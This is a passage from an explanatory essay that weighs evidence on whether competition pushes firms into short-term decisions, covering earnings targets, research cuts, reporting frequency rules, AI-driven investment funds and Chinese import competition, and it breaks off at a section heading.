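# Does market competition force firms into short-term decisions and punish those that refuse?

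## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Corporate short-termism means favouring a company's immediate results over its value in later years. Many executives and economists blame competition for it. In their view, a manager may want to spend more on research or wait until a product is safe, but would lose customers to a rival that did the opposite. People use the same reasoning to explain why firms pollute, pay bribes or manipulate their accounts.

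*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) makes the argument in about its strongest form. Suppose children cost less to employ than adults, even allowing for what they produce. If one shoe factory hires them and cuts its price, the others must hire children too or close. This can happen even if no owner is greedy and all of them dislike it. Shleifer did not expect public opinion to save a factory that refuses, since most shoppers want cheap shoes and do not care who made them. He was nearly as pessimistic about firms that keep honest accounts while rivals inflate theirs, because they might not stay independent "long enough for reality to intervene". He did think competition improves conduct in the very long run, because it makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical behaviour.

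The argument is now common in the AI industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Statements like this show that people who run competing firms believe the argument, but they are weaker evidence that it is true, because a firm that wants to move fast has a reason to say that its rivals leave it no choice.

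Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds a more mixed view than the petition suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives, yet he describes his company's strategy as a bet that a firm can build carefully, succeed commercially and make safety something its rivals have to compete on. He commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whatever other firms do, but he thinks limits on the speed of development need coordination. On this view, a firm can sustain some kinds of restraint alone but not others, and identifying which requires evidence.

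### Two claims

The argument combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The behaviour claim is that competitive pressure changes what managers choose. The selection claim is that firms that refuse to make the same choice as their rivals lose out to them.

If only the behaviour claim holds, managers are yielding to pressure their firms could survive resisting, and a resolute board could tell them to stop. If only the selection claim holds, managers don't change course, but the industry still becomes short-sighted because careful firms shrink or close. Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) made the best-known case for this kind of selection, in which unprofitable firms disappear whatever their managers intend. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) draws on Alchian to argue that a firm is heading for bankruptcy if it uses productivity gains to shorten working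 hours while its rivals use them to expand output. Dan Hendrycks applies the argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), writing that companies that resist handing decisions to capable AI systems "will simply be outcompeted".

If markets favour the most profitable firms, and short-sighted firms forgo profit, then competition should eliminate the short-sighted ones, which people who make the argument often overlook. Competition can eliminate a patient firm only if something ends that firm before its patience pays off, such as running out of cash or being bought by a rival with a higher share price. No such event is needed when the harmful choice really is the profitable one, so the argument depends a good deal on which kind of choice is at issue.

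### Myopic and non-cooperative decisions

A myopic decision raises a firm's current results but lowers its total value over time. Even a far-sighted firm may make a non-cooperative decision, which benefits that firm but leaves the whole group of firms, or the public, worse off.

Mark Roe of Harvard Law School draws nearly the same line in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022). He counts cuts to worthwhile research as short-termism, along with share buybacks by firms that had a better use for the money. He excludes pollution, mistreatment of workers and financial crises, which he thinks people tend to blame on short horizons by mistake. A firm pollutes because it can push the cost onto outsiders (an externality), and even a firm with an excellent long-term plan can do so for a century. The two kinds of problem therefore need different remedies. A tax on share trading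 might lengthen investors' horizons, but Roe expects it to do little or nothing for the climate. He also notes that empirical studies disagree about how much short-termism there is.

To identify a myopic decision, we need to compare money now with money later. The present value of a future sum is what it is worth today after discounting for the wait. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 130 in three years. If the firm's investors could earn 8% a year elsewhere at the same risk, the 130 is worth 130 / 1.08³, or about 103, today. That is more than 100, so the project adds value. A manager who discounts at 15% gets 130 / 1.15³, or about 85, and turns it down. The project returns roughly 9.1% a year, so any required rate above that would lead to rejection. If 8% is the right rate, rejecting the project is myopic because it costs the owners about 3 in today's money.

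Economists often express this as a discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm puts on next period relative to this one. More patient firms have higher discount factors. With a yearly interest rate R, the factor is 1 / (1 + R), or 0.93 at 8% and 0.87 at 15%.

These rates are close to what large firms report. For *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) had a team read 74,000 paragraphs from companies' conference calls with investors between 2002 and 2021. The team noted each firm's estimate of its cost of capital (what its lenders and shareholders require) and its hurdle rate (the lowest return it accepts on a new project). The averages were 8.4% and 15.7%. The software company Intuit, for example, gave a cost of capital of 9 to 9.5% in 2014 and a hurdle rate of 15%. Much of the gap exists because many firms leave head-office costs out of their project forecasts and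 raise the hurdle rate to make up for it. Among firms that clearly counted all such costs, the average hurdle rate was 11.5%, still about three percentage points above the average cost of capital. When the gap widened by one percentage point, a firm's investment rate over the following year fell by 0.8 percentage points.

Since 2002, the gap between firms' hurdle rates and their cost of capital has widened among firms with more market power but not much among firms with little, which suggests that competition is not the cause. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) also reports a larger gap among firms that face little competition. This may be because a firm in a crowded market seldom finds projects that return far more than its cost of capital, so one that insisted on 15% would hardly invest at all. Stock-market investors do not seem to be the whole explanation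 either. In a 2026 survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, 38% of organisations set hurdle rates above their cost of capital, and smaller or privately held firms were especially likely to do so. A high hurdle rate also does not prove that a firm is short-sighted. Managers on the calls defended theirs as a guard against expansion for its own sake.

### The price war

Non-cooperative decisions require a different tool, the prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies, because any company that slows down alone risks losing to the others. Pricing is a simpler example.

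Suppose two firms sell the same product at the same cost. If both charge a high price, they split a yearly profit of 100 and each gets 50. If only one charges a lower price, it takes every customer and earns 60, while the other earns nothing. If both charge the lower price, each earns 30. A firm therefore gains by cutting whatever its rival does, since it earns 60 instead of 50 if the rival keeps its price high, and 30 instead of nothing if the rival cuts. So both cut, and each earns 30 instead of 50. The same reasoning applies to each further cut until the price is down to cost. Both firms reach this point by making the best reply available to them, not by misjudging their future.

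That is the result when the firms meet once. When they meet every year, each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, work through the standard case. N equal firms charge the monopoly price and share a profit of π each period. All of them expect that if anyone undercuts, the price will fall to cost and stay there. With discount factor δ, a firm that keeps to the high price can look forward to

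(π / N) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [N(1 − δ)].

A firm that shaves its price by a hair takes almost the whole π once, and nothing afterwards. Restraint is worth it if

π / [N(1 − δ)] ≥ π, which rearranges to δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

The condition depends only on patience and the number of rivals, not on the size of the market. It can also be written as a maximum interest rate per period of 1 / (N − 1).

| Number of firms | Lowest discount factor that sustains the high price | Highest interest rate per period |
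|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% |

Firms need more patience to keep prices high when they have more rivals, for two reasons. A firm with a tenth of the market gains more by taking the rest than a firm with half of it does, and it loses less when the high price collapses. If firms set prices once a year and use the discount rates from the project example, a group of up to 13 can hold the high price at 8%, but a group of no more than 7 can do so at 15%. Impatience can therefore turn a cooperative industry into a non-cooperative one, which is one reason people confuse the two problems.

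It is easy to read too much into the formula. A period is the time a cheater has before the others respond. If they respond within a month, a group of 86 firms discounting at 15% a year could in principle keep cooperating, which is implausible for a real industry. The model leaves out new entrants, differences in cost and the difficulty of reaching an understanding among many firms, all of which make cooperation harder, according to Ivaldi and colleagues. Fluctuating interest rates also weaken cooperation. In *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, Dal Bó (2007) found that collusive prices fall as the discount factor becomes more volatile, even if its average stays the same. The condition shows only that cooperation can last, and economic theory offers little help in predicting whether a given industry will begin to cooperate.

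Cooperation here also means cooperation among the firms. Customers gain from a price war, and competition law exists partly to stop firms from agreeing to end one. Repeated dealings between firms may not help at all when the damage falls on outsiders. A rival can answer a price cut with its own, but people downstream of a factory can't retaliate in kind, so a patient polluter has no more reason to stop than an impatient one unless a regulator, a court or its customers give it a reason.

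### Customers, investors and the job market for managers

Managers face competitive pressure from customers who can buy elsewhere, investors who can sell their shares or withhold money, and employers who decide which managers to hire and what to pay them.

In the child-labour example, competition works through customers. Shleifer assumes that owners pay for ethical conduct out of their income, as they would for any other good. When rivals' cheaper methods push prices down, owners' incomes fall and they buy less of it. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model in *The Morality of Markets* (2023), fiercer competition need not make ethical conduct more costly. If a farm earns 10 on each unit and would lose 5 units of sales by treating its animals better, doing so costs it 50. Under fiercer competition it would lose 10 units but earn only 5 on each, so the cost is still 50. The larger loss of sales and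 the lower margin cancel exactly in their model, provided prices are free to move, the cost of behaving well rises in proportion to output, and owners weigh the harm in proportion to what they sell.

The cancellation fails when a regulator fixes the price, because then the margin does not shrink. It also fails when the most scrupulous firm would lose money by acting as it prefers, and so has to imitate the others. Both theories therefore predict that a firm near break-even will abandon its preferred conduct, but they differ on firms with comfortable profits. Evidence that these firms also cut corners when competition increases would favour Shleifer's theory.

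Investors put pressure on firms through the cost of capital. Shleifer argues that in the technology boom of the late 1990s, a firm with inflated earnings could raise money cheaply and buy other companies with its shares, while a firm with honest accounts risked being taken over. The job market for managers puts pressure on executives themselves. If some executives are better than others at keeping a share price above what the business is worth, shareholders who plan to sell will pay a great deal for them, even if they add nothing to profits. An executive who refuses to prop up the share price may lose the job, even though refusing would have been better for the company.

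These pressures can conflict. A price cut pleases customers but may alarm investors. Cancelling a research programme lifts this year's earnings but can leave the firm with nothing new to sell in five years. Investors can also be patient, as they were when they bought new shares in young companies such as Amazon that were still making losses. Each group can reward restraint, too. Dewatripont and Tirole allow for customers who pay more for an ethically made product, workers who accept lower wages at a firm they respect, and investors who accept lower returns. "Competition" is therefore too broad a cause to test, and evidence from any case has to show who applied the pressure and what they wanted.

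### Four questions for every case

1. Did pressure change the choice? An executive's word is not enough, since "the market made us do it" is a convenient excuse. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, events that expose some firms and not others to a change almost as if by chance, so that one can compare the two groups.

2. Did the choice hurt the firm's own long-run value? A firm that drops a bad research project has saved money, and one that dumps waste may be richer for it in twenty years. Lower spending alone does not establish myopia.

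3. Did resisters lose? The comparison has to be with firms that went along, over the same years, with the failures on both sides included. Resisters that survived are easy to find, because they are still there to be interviewed. The ones that closed early left less behind.

4. Was the loss lasting or temporary? A resister may trail its rivals for three years and then overtake them. If its cash runs out in the second year, or its board replaces the chief executive, the recovery never comes, however sound the original decision was. The length of the wait matters as much as the size of the loss, and so does who was in a position to end it.

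## Quarterly earnings targets and the cutting of investment

Companies listed on a US stock exchange report their profits every quarter, and investors compare the results with forecasts that analysts at banks and brokers published beforehand. A common complaint is that managers cut research, training or maintenance to avoid falling short of the forecasts. This pressure comes more from investors and the job market for managers than from rival firms, and a listed monopolist would face it too.

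Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may sacrifice long-term value even when investors make no mistakes, and that caring more about today's share price makes the problem worse. Many economists had dismissed complaints about short-termism, reasoning that investors who know managers dress up their results will mark the figures down, so managers should gain nothing by it. Michael Jensen had argued in 1986 that managers behave short-sightedly when they care too little about the share price or misunderstand what moves it.

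### Inflating earnings that fool nobody

In Jeremy Stein's model, managers can raise this year's profit by giving up a larger amount of next year's. For example, they might put fewer staff on each client's account and lose some of the clients later. Investors see this year's profit but can't tell how much of it was gained this way.

Suppose a firm run for the long term would earn 100 every year, but its managers can raise this year's earnings to 105 by giving up 6 next year. If investors require an 8% annual return, that 6 is worth about 5.56 today, so the owners lose 0.56. Investors expect this and assume that every firm has inflated its earnings by 5. When a firm that has done so reports 105, they correctly infer that it would otherwise have earned 100. But when an honest firm reports 100, they infer 95 and pay too little for its shares. A manager who plans to sell shares this year therefore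 does better to inflate earnings, even though investors already expect it.

Owners would be better off if every firm were honest, but that would not last. If investors took reports at face value, a firm that earned less than 105 could report 105 and investors would believe it. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma in which the players are managers and the stock market rather than two rival firms.

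The honest firm's disadvantage is brief. In the second year, the inflating firm adds another 5 to its earnings but loses 6 because of the first year's inflation, so it reports 99. Investors correct for this by adding 6 and subtracting 5, which gives 100. They apply the same correction to the honest firm and slightly overestimate its earnings, because it has no loss from earlier inflation.

| | Reported, year 1 | Investors' estimate, year 1 | Reported, year 2 | Investors' estimate, year 2 |
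|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflating firm | 105 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Honest firm | 100 | 95 | 100 | 101 |

Stein's equations imply this pattern, though he does not follow an honest firm from year to year. Refusing to inflate earnings hurts a firm only if its owners have to sell at the first year's price. Stein mentions two ways this can happen before the price recovers. The firm may need to issue new shares to pay for its investments, or it may face a takeover bid.

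How far managers go depends on the required return R and on two other numbers. Let s be the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell at the current price. Let a be the amount by which investors raise their forecast of every later year's earnings when this year's come in 1 higher. A permanent increase of a is worth a / R today, so each extra 1 of reported profit adds a / R to the value of the firm's shares. Managers keep borrowing until the last 1 of extra profit costs the firm, next year,

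[(1 + R) / (1 − s)] × [1 + (s × a) / R].

If managers never sell, s is 0 and the expression is 1 + R, so they accept every project that returns more than 8%. If they expect to sell a tenth of their shares and a is 0.2, the expression equals 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. They will give up 1.50 next year to get 1 now, so they reject projects that return less than 50%. These inputs are invented, and 50% is far above the average hurdle rate of 15.7% that Gormsen and Huber found. But Stein's result covers only spending that outsiders cannot identify in the accounts, such as spending on looking after clients, and companies do not announce hurdle rates for that.

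Stein expected spending on factories and equipment to be the least likely to be cut, since investors can see it. His one case study, of the chip company Analog Devices, is suggestive. In 1980 the company set up a venture fund to back small technology firms, whose losses stayed out of its income statement until a change in accounting standards brought them in from 1985. The fund's new investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then rose to $6.1 million in 1987, while the company's in-house research kept growing as a share of sales. This is only one company, though, and it reported the new losses on a separate line, which by Stein's reasoning should have softened the effect.

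### What finance executives admit to

In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked 401 finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, how they handle earnings targets. They found that 78% would give up some economic value to keep earnings smooth. They also reported in a draft that most would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing the current quarter's forecast. Executives were more willing to make such cuts than to adjust the accounts within the rules, perhaps because the recent Enron fraud had made any accounting adjustment look suspect.

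About one in ten of the people approached took part, and executives may repeat what they learned in business school. But they were admitting to something unflattering, so they had little obvious reason to exaggerate it.

Most of the executives also thought they were choosing correctly. They believed investors assume that any sound company can find an extra cent or two per share, so a company that misses by a cent must have something to hide. Stein's honest firm is in a similar position, because investors assume its earnings of 100 are really 95. If a miss does make it harder for a company to raise money, a small sacrifice to avoid one may be best for its owners, in which case it isn't myopic. The executives described the pressure and their response to it, but their answers can't establish that the response left their companies worth less.

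### Firms just above and just below the forecast

If managers cut spending to reach a target, firms that just reach it should differ from firms that just miss. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) compares the two groups using data on about 1,500 US companies from 1990 to 2018. Profits often land just above the forecast and rarely just below it. Research is an obvious place to cut, because a typical firm in the data spends the equivalent of 60% of its profits on it.

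| Outcome | Firms that just met the forecast, compared with firms that just missed |
|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | 4.4 percentage points lower |
| Growth in selling and administrative spending, including advertising | 3.5 points lower |
| Growth in spending on plant and equipment | 2.0 points lower, within the range of chance |
| Growth in patents over the next four years | 23 points lower |
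| Pay of the top executives | 3.6% higher |
| Chance that a top executive leaves within a year | 2.8 points lower, against an average of 12.3% |
| Share return around the announcement | 4.4 points higher |

The spending that firms cut to meet earnings targets follows the accounting rules. A company must subtract research and advertising from profit at once, but it spreads the cost of a machine over the machine's life, so cancelling the machine adds little to this quarter's profit. Stein thought research would have some protection because investors can see spending on it in the accounts, but in Terry's data this does not seem to have been enough to prevent cuts.

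Terry says these comparisons are not causal. Firms have some control over whether they meet the target, and a healthy company can more easily bear the cut needed to meet it. The gap in research growth is good evidence that some firms cut research to reach the target, but it does not measure how much research the targets prevent. The penalties for missing a target also apply whatever the cause. A company can miss because it refused to cut research or because its products sold badly, and only in the first case has it resisted short-term pressure.

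Shore (2023) comes closer to showing cause and effect. When two brokerage firms merge, some of the analysts covering a company change. Because some analysts are habitually more optimistic than others, the average forecast moves for reasons unrelated to the company's business. Shore found that reported earnings moved one for one with the forecast, mainly because companies adjusted their accruals, the accounting entries that decide in which period a sale or cost counts. This is strong evidence that forecasts affect what companies do, but the effect is largely on bookkeeping, which is hard to reconcile with executives' stated preference for cutting actual spending.

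Tong and Zhang (2023), in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?*, found that the market marked down companies that cut research to meet short-term earnings goals, especially those with sophisticated investors. The market may therefore favour a firm that refuses to make such cuts, provided investors can tell why its earnings were lower.

### Who pays for the missing research

To estimate the cost, Terry built a model of the whole economy and fitted it to the same data. In the model, managers like research more than their owners do, because it brings prestige and a larger organization to run. Boards therefore punish them for missing profit targets. This does some harm, since managers sometimes cut research just to meet a target, but it also curbs their overspending. On balance, the pressure raises the value of the average firm by about 1%.

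The rest of the economy loses when a firm cuts research, because other companies learn from that research without paying for it. Terry estimates that the cuts lower growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, which leaves output about 0.25% lower after five years. He estimates that they reduce welfare by about 1%, roughly what other economists have estimated for inflation. If this is right, firms that cut research to hit earnings targets are being uncooperative more than short-sighted, and a long-term shareholder would have no reason to object.

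That conclusion depends heavily on how the model is built. In an earlier version, which Terry summarised for VoxEU, the pressure lowered firm value by about 1% and growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In the 2023 model, boards set the pressure at whatever level is best for the firm, so its effect on the firm could hardly be negative. It is an open question whether real boards are that shrewd and whether managers left alone would overspend on research, and the answers determine whether the pressure helps or harms firms. The public loses in both versions of the model.

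### Vesting dates and private ownership

Stein's model predicts that managers will inflate earnings more when they are about to sell shares. Companies often pay executives in shares that they can sell only after a set number of years, when the shares "vest". *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), by Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen, uses vesting dates to test the prediction. These dates are mostly set by grants made several years earlier, so they should have little to do with how good a company's projects are in a given quarter. In quarters when more of a chief executive's shares vested, growth in research and capital spending was lower, and companies gave more upbeat earnings guidance.

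This is the best evidence that pressure from the share price changes what companies invest in. Trimming waste is an unlikely explanation for the cuts, because waste has no obvious reason to build up until the chief executive is free to sell shares. The finding also weakens the excuse that the market leaves executives no choice, since a board decides when its chief executive's shares vest and can set a later date without its competitors' agreement.

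Another approach is to compare listed companies with private ones, which have no share price to protect. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist matched US firms of similar size in the same industries. The listed firms invested substantially less and responded less to good investment opportunities. The difference was greatest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, as one would expect if short-term pressure were the cause.

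However, firms choose whether to list, and matching on size and industry can't remove every difference between those that do and those that don't. Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) used US tax returns in *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* and found the opposite, that listed firms invested more overall, particularly in research. The results may differ partly because of what each team counted, since Asker and his co-authors measured spending on fixed assets. A listing makes it easier to pay for risky research that no bank would lend against, and for many firms that benefit may outweigh the pressure. The public-private comparison therefore supports the behaviour claim much less strongly than the vesting study does.

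### Investment funds that adopt AI

Huang and You (2026), in *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, studied 3,642 actively managed US share funds between 2010 and 2023 to test whether AI is shortening investors' horizons. People run all of these funds, and Huang and You count a fund as AI-driven from the quarter it first has a manager with AI expertise. They identified these managers by having a language model read managers' biographies and then checking the results by hand. By 2023 there were 172 AI-driven funds, about 8% of the sample, with $2.2 trillion under management.

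They expected AI to make investment funds focus more on the short term, for two reasons. Machine learning needs many examples, and a decade contains 40 quarters but only three separate three-year periods. A correct forecast of next quarter's earnings also pays off within months, while a fund that acts on a two-year forecast is exposed to anything that goes wrong in the meantime.

Huang and You found that portfolio turnover, the rate at which a fund replaces its holdings, rose from 0.60 to 0.81 after funds adopted AI and stayed at about 0.60 in similar funds that did not. Allowing for other differences between the funds reduced the increase to about 0.05. After adoption, the funds' trades predicted company earnings over the next four quarters more accurately, but earnings nine to twelve quarters ahead less accurately. This was true even of shares that a fund owned both before and after adopting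 AI, so the funds had not just moved into companies that are easier to predict in the short run.

When AI funds owned more of a company, its share price also carried more information about the coming year's earnings and less about earnings two to three years out. The company's investment followed its share price less closely. To check that AI funds were not just choosing unusual companies, Huang and You looked at companies whose existing shareholders started using AI, and found the same changes.

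The study does not show that these companies cut investment. When a share price contains less information about the distant future, a sensible manager may rely on the company's own information instead, and Huang and You accept that investment could be just as good as before. Most of their data also comes from before ChatGPT, and newer systems may be better at long-range analysis. AI-driven hedge funds also held only roughly 1.2 to 1.4% of US hedge-fund assets between 2022 and 2024, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026).

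Indirect evidence suggests that the companies might eventually respond. Bushee (1999), in *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior*, looked at firms that could reverse a fall in earnings by cutting research. Managers were less likely to make such cuts when large institutions such as pension funds owned more of the company, but more likely when many of the owners were institutions that traded frequently and followed recent price movements. If AI makes more funds trade that way, Bushee's result suggests that the companies they own will be more likely to cut research. Nobody has yet tested this directly for AI funds.

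### The sceptics

Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago pointed out in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that people have been making this complaint since around 1980. If companies had been cutting worthwhile projects all that time, he argued, their profits should have suffered by then, but US corporate profits were near record highs as a share of the economy. Mark Roe, whose definition of short-termism excludes pollution and other externalities, adds that corporate research spending has risen over the decades. Both note that investors have valued young companies with little or no profit very highly, which they would not do if they looked only at the next quarter.

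The valuations rule out the claim that investors ignore the distant future. They are weaker evidence against Stein's argument, because he answered this point in 1989. A biotechnology start-up's current earnings are almost useless for predicting its future, so investors pay little attention to them and its managers gain little by inflating them. In the worked example, setting a to 0 reduces the hurdle rate from 50% to 20%. A mature company's earnings are a much better guide to its future, so its managers feel more pressure to inflate them.

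He had a similar reply to the finding that share prices usually rise when a company announces more investment. If managers accept only projects that meet too high a standard, any project they announce must be unusually good, and investors are right to welcome it. The price rise is not evidence about the decent projects that managers turned down.

Ownership data gives the sceptics better support. McConnell and Wahal, in *Do Institution Investors Exacerbate Managerial Myopia?*, examined more than 2,500 firms from 1987 to 1994 and found that those with more institutional shareholders spent more on research and on plant and equipment. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that professional investors in general force companies to cut investment, though it fits Bushee's finding that one kind of institution does the harm.

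Rising research spending is weaker evidence, because it could have risen faster without the pressure. Companies can also change what they study without changing how much they spend. According to research described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), firms targeted by activist hedge funds moved from scientific research towards more commercial work. Companies are least able to keep the benefits of scientific research to themselves, so this shift could deprive the public of substantial benefits even if research budgets stay the same.

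Kaplan's point that profits have not declined is a serious problem for the view that short-termism has done large and growing damage to companies. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* finds some support in earlier research for the view that horizons have shortened, but this does not answer Kaplan. His point has little force against Terry's estimate, though. A loss of 0.05 points of growth a year would be too small to see in the national statistics, and in the 2023 model the pressure makes firms slightly more valuable, so one would expect healthy profits. Kaplan's evidence therefore counts against myopia, but hardly at all against the non-cooperative version of the problem.

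### Does reporting less often help?

If quarterly reports cause managers to cut investment, changing how often companies report should change how much they invest. The United States has tried several reporting schedules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, required quarterly sales figures from some of them from 1946 to 1953, according to its *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). It required half-yearly reports from 1955 and full quarterly reports from 1970.

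Companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports at different times between 1950 and 1970. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam compared companies that had just switched with those that had not. They found that investment fell considerably after a company began to report more often. They considered other explanations, including that more frequent reporting had curbed wasteful investment, and concluded that managers' short-sightedness fitted the evidence best.

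Britain required listed companies to publish quarterly statements from 2007 until November 2014. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017) that neither introducing nor ending the requirement had a measurable effect on investment. Fewer than 10% of companies had stopped publishing the statements by the end of 2015, and those that did tended to lose some of the analysts who covered them.

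The two results may both be correct. The American half-yearly report of 1955 had to include sales and net income, so it gave investors a new profit figure to react to. A British quarterly statement could describe how business was going without giving a profit figure, so managers had less reason to cut research. Few British companies stopped quarterly reporting, and those that did chose to, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. Still, the British case is more recent and closer to what American regulators now propose, which is to stop requiring quarterly reports from companies whose investors already expect quarterly news.

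The reluctance to stop is itself informative. A company that goes quiet while its competitors keep reporting invites the suspicion that it has bad news, much as a company that misses its forecast by a cent does. Permission to report less often helps only if a company can use it without looking worse than its peers. (Some companies have taken the separate step of refusing to issue earnings forecasts of their own while still reporting every quarter.)

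On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to let public companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly ones. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) traces the proposal to the SEC chairman's wish for more companies to go public and to a call from President Trump in September 2025. Trump made the short-termism argument, saying that the change would let managers concentrate on running their companies and contrasting American quarterly management with the much longer view he attributed to China. The SEC opens its own case by arguing instead that companies differ in how easily they can bear the cost of reporting, how mature their business is and what their investors expect, and that a lighter burden might persuade more of them to list or stay listed.

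Companies that chose semiannual reporting could still publish quarterly results in press releases, as Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* notes, and the British experience suggests that most would. The proposal also does not change stock exchange rules. Nasdaq requires its listed companies to give shareholders quarterly figures, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies*, although the law firm expects exchanges to consider changing such rules.

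Most of the objections to half-yearly reporting concern information rather than investment. In *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, Almazora (2026) reports that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute, which represent or certify financial professionals, warned that it would widen the gap between well-informed and ordinary investors and raise costs for advisers and their clients. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, objects that more options may leave the market less standardised. The SEC gave uniform standards as a reason for quarterly reports when it proposed them in 1969. A group of Wharton professors, in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), concluded that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated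 the harms.

The SEC had not adopted a final rule when the Wharton article appeared on 24 November 2026. If it adopts one before the end of the year, companies whose financial year ends in December could first opt for half-yearly reports in early 2027, according to Debevoise's *Breaking the Quarterly Cycle* (2026). Researchers would then have a second group of companies to compare with those that keep reporting quarterly. But the companies would again have chosen how often to report, so a difference in research spending could reflect the kind of company that opts out rather than the effect of reporting less often.

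## Chinese import competition and spending on research

Earnings targets put pressure on managers through investors. To study pressure from rival products, economists have used China's rise as an exporter, which affected some Western industries much more than others. China's share of US manufacturing imports grew from 6.7% in 1991 to 25% in 2007, according to *Can Innovation Help U.S. Manufacturing Firms Escape Import Competition from China?* (Hombert and Matray, 2016). Makers of textiles, furniture and electronics faced fast-growing Chinese competition, while makers of food, tobacco and petroleum products faced hardly any. China's export growth came mostly from changes inside China, such as migration to the cities, access to foreign technology and entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. Because the exposed firms did not cause this growth, economists can treat it as a natural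 experiment.

If competition forces firms into short-term decisions, firms exposed to Chinese imports should have cut research more than sheltered firms did. If it punishes firms that plan for the long term, those with a long record of research should have suffered most.

### Why competition can push research either way

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1943 that firms invent to earn high profits for a while, so competition that quickly removes those profits also removes the reason to invent. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a competitive firm, because some of its new profit only replaces profit it already had. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues combined both ideas in one model in *Competition and Innovation* (2005).

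Each industry in the model has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. If one firm is ahead, it takes all the profit. Level firms make a profit only if they avoid a price war, and they earn less when competition is fiercer.

Suppose a leader makes a profit of 50 a year, firms level with each other make 20 each, and a follower makes 0. A level firm that invents something moves ahead and raises its profit by 30. If competition cuts level firms' profit to 5, the same invention raises its profit by 45, so it does more research to escape the competition. A follower does less, because catching up now raises its profit by only 5 instead of 20.

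Competition also changes how often firms are level. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate and stay level for a long time, so more competition speeds up innovation overall. When competition is already intense, one firm soon pulls ahead and the follower has little reason to try to catch up, so more competition slows innovation. As competition increases, innovation therefore rises and then falls, in an inverted U.

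The equations are short. Let π be a leader's profit as a share of its sales, and h the rate at which a follower catches up by copying alone. Let c measure competition, as 1 minus a level firm's profit as a share of a leader's. A level firm then invents at the rate n, and a follower at the rate m:

n = √(h² + 2cπ) − h

m = √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n

The whole industry advances at the rate 4n(m + h) / (2n + m + h). The table uses invented values of 0.5 for π and 0.3 for h.

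| Level firm's profit, as a share of a leader's | Level firm's research rate | Follower's research rate | Share of time the firms are level | Industry's rate of advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no price competition) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 27.5% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 0% (full price war) | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

In this example, individual firms change their research a great deal, but the industry's total barely changes. With other values of π and h, the total can rise throughout or fall throughout.

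The firms in these equations value distant profits as much as today's. A follower that cuts its research when competition increases is therefore maximizing its lifetime profit, not being short-sighted.

Aghion and his co-authors tested the theory on 311 British listed firms between 1973 and 1994. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition by how thin profit margins were. Patenting peaked in industries with margins of around 5% of sales, close to the typical margin in the data. The pattern held when they considered only changes in competition caused by government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market.

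Results from later studies of the inverted U between competition and innovation have been mixed. In *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) cite supporting evidence from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, but also a study of Spain in which competition raised innovation and one of the United States in which competition lowered it. They think the inverted U has "held up reasonably well" and that the relationship is more often positive than negative, though Rachel Griffith also helped develop the original theory.

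### European firms and the end of textile quotas

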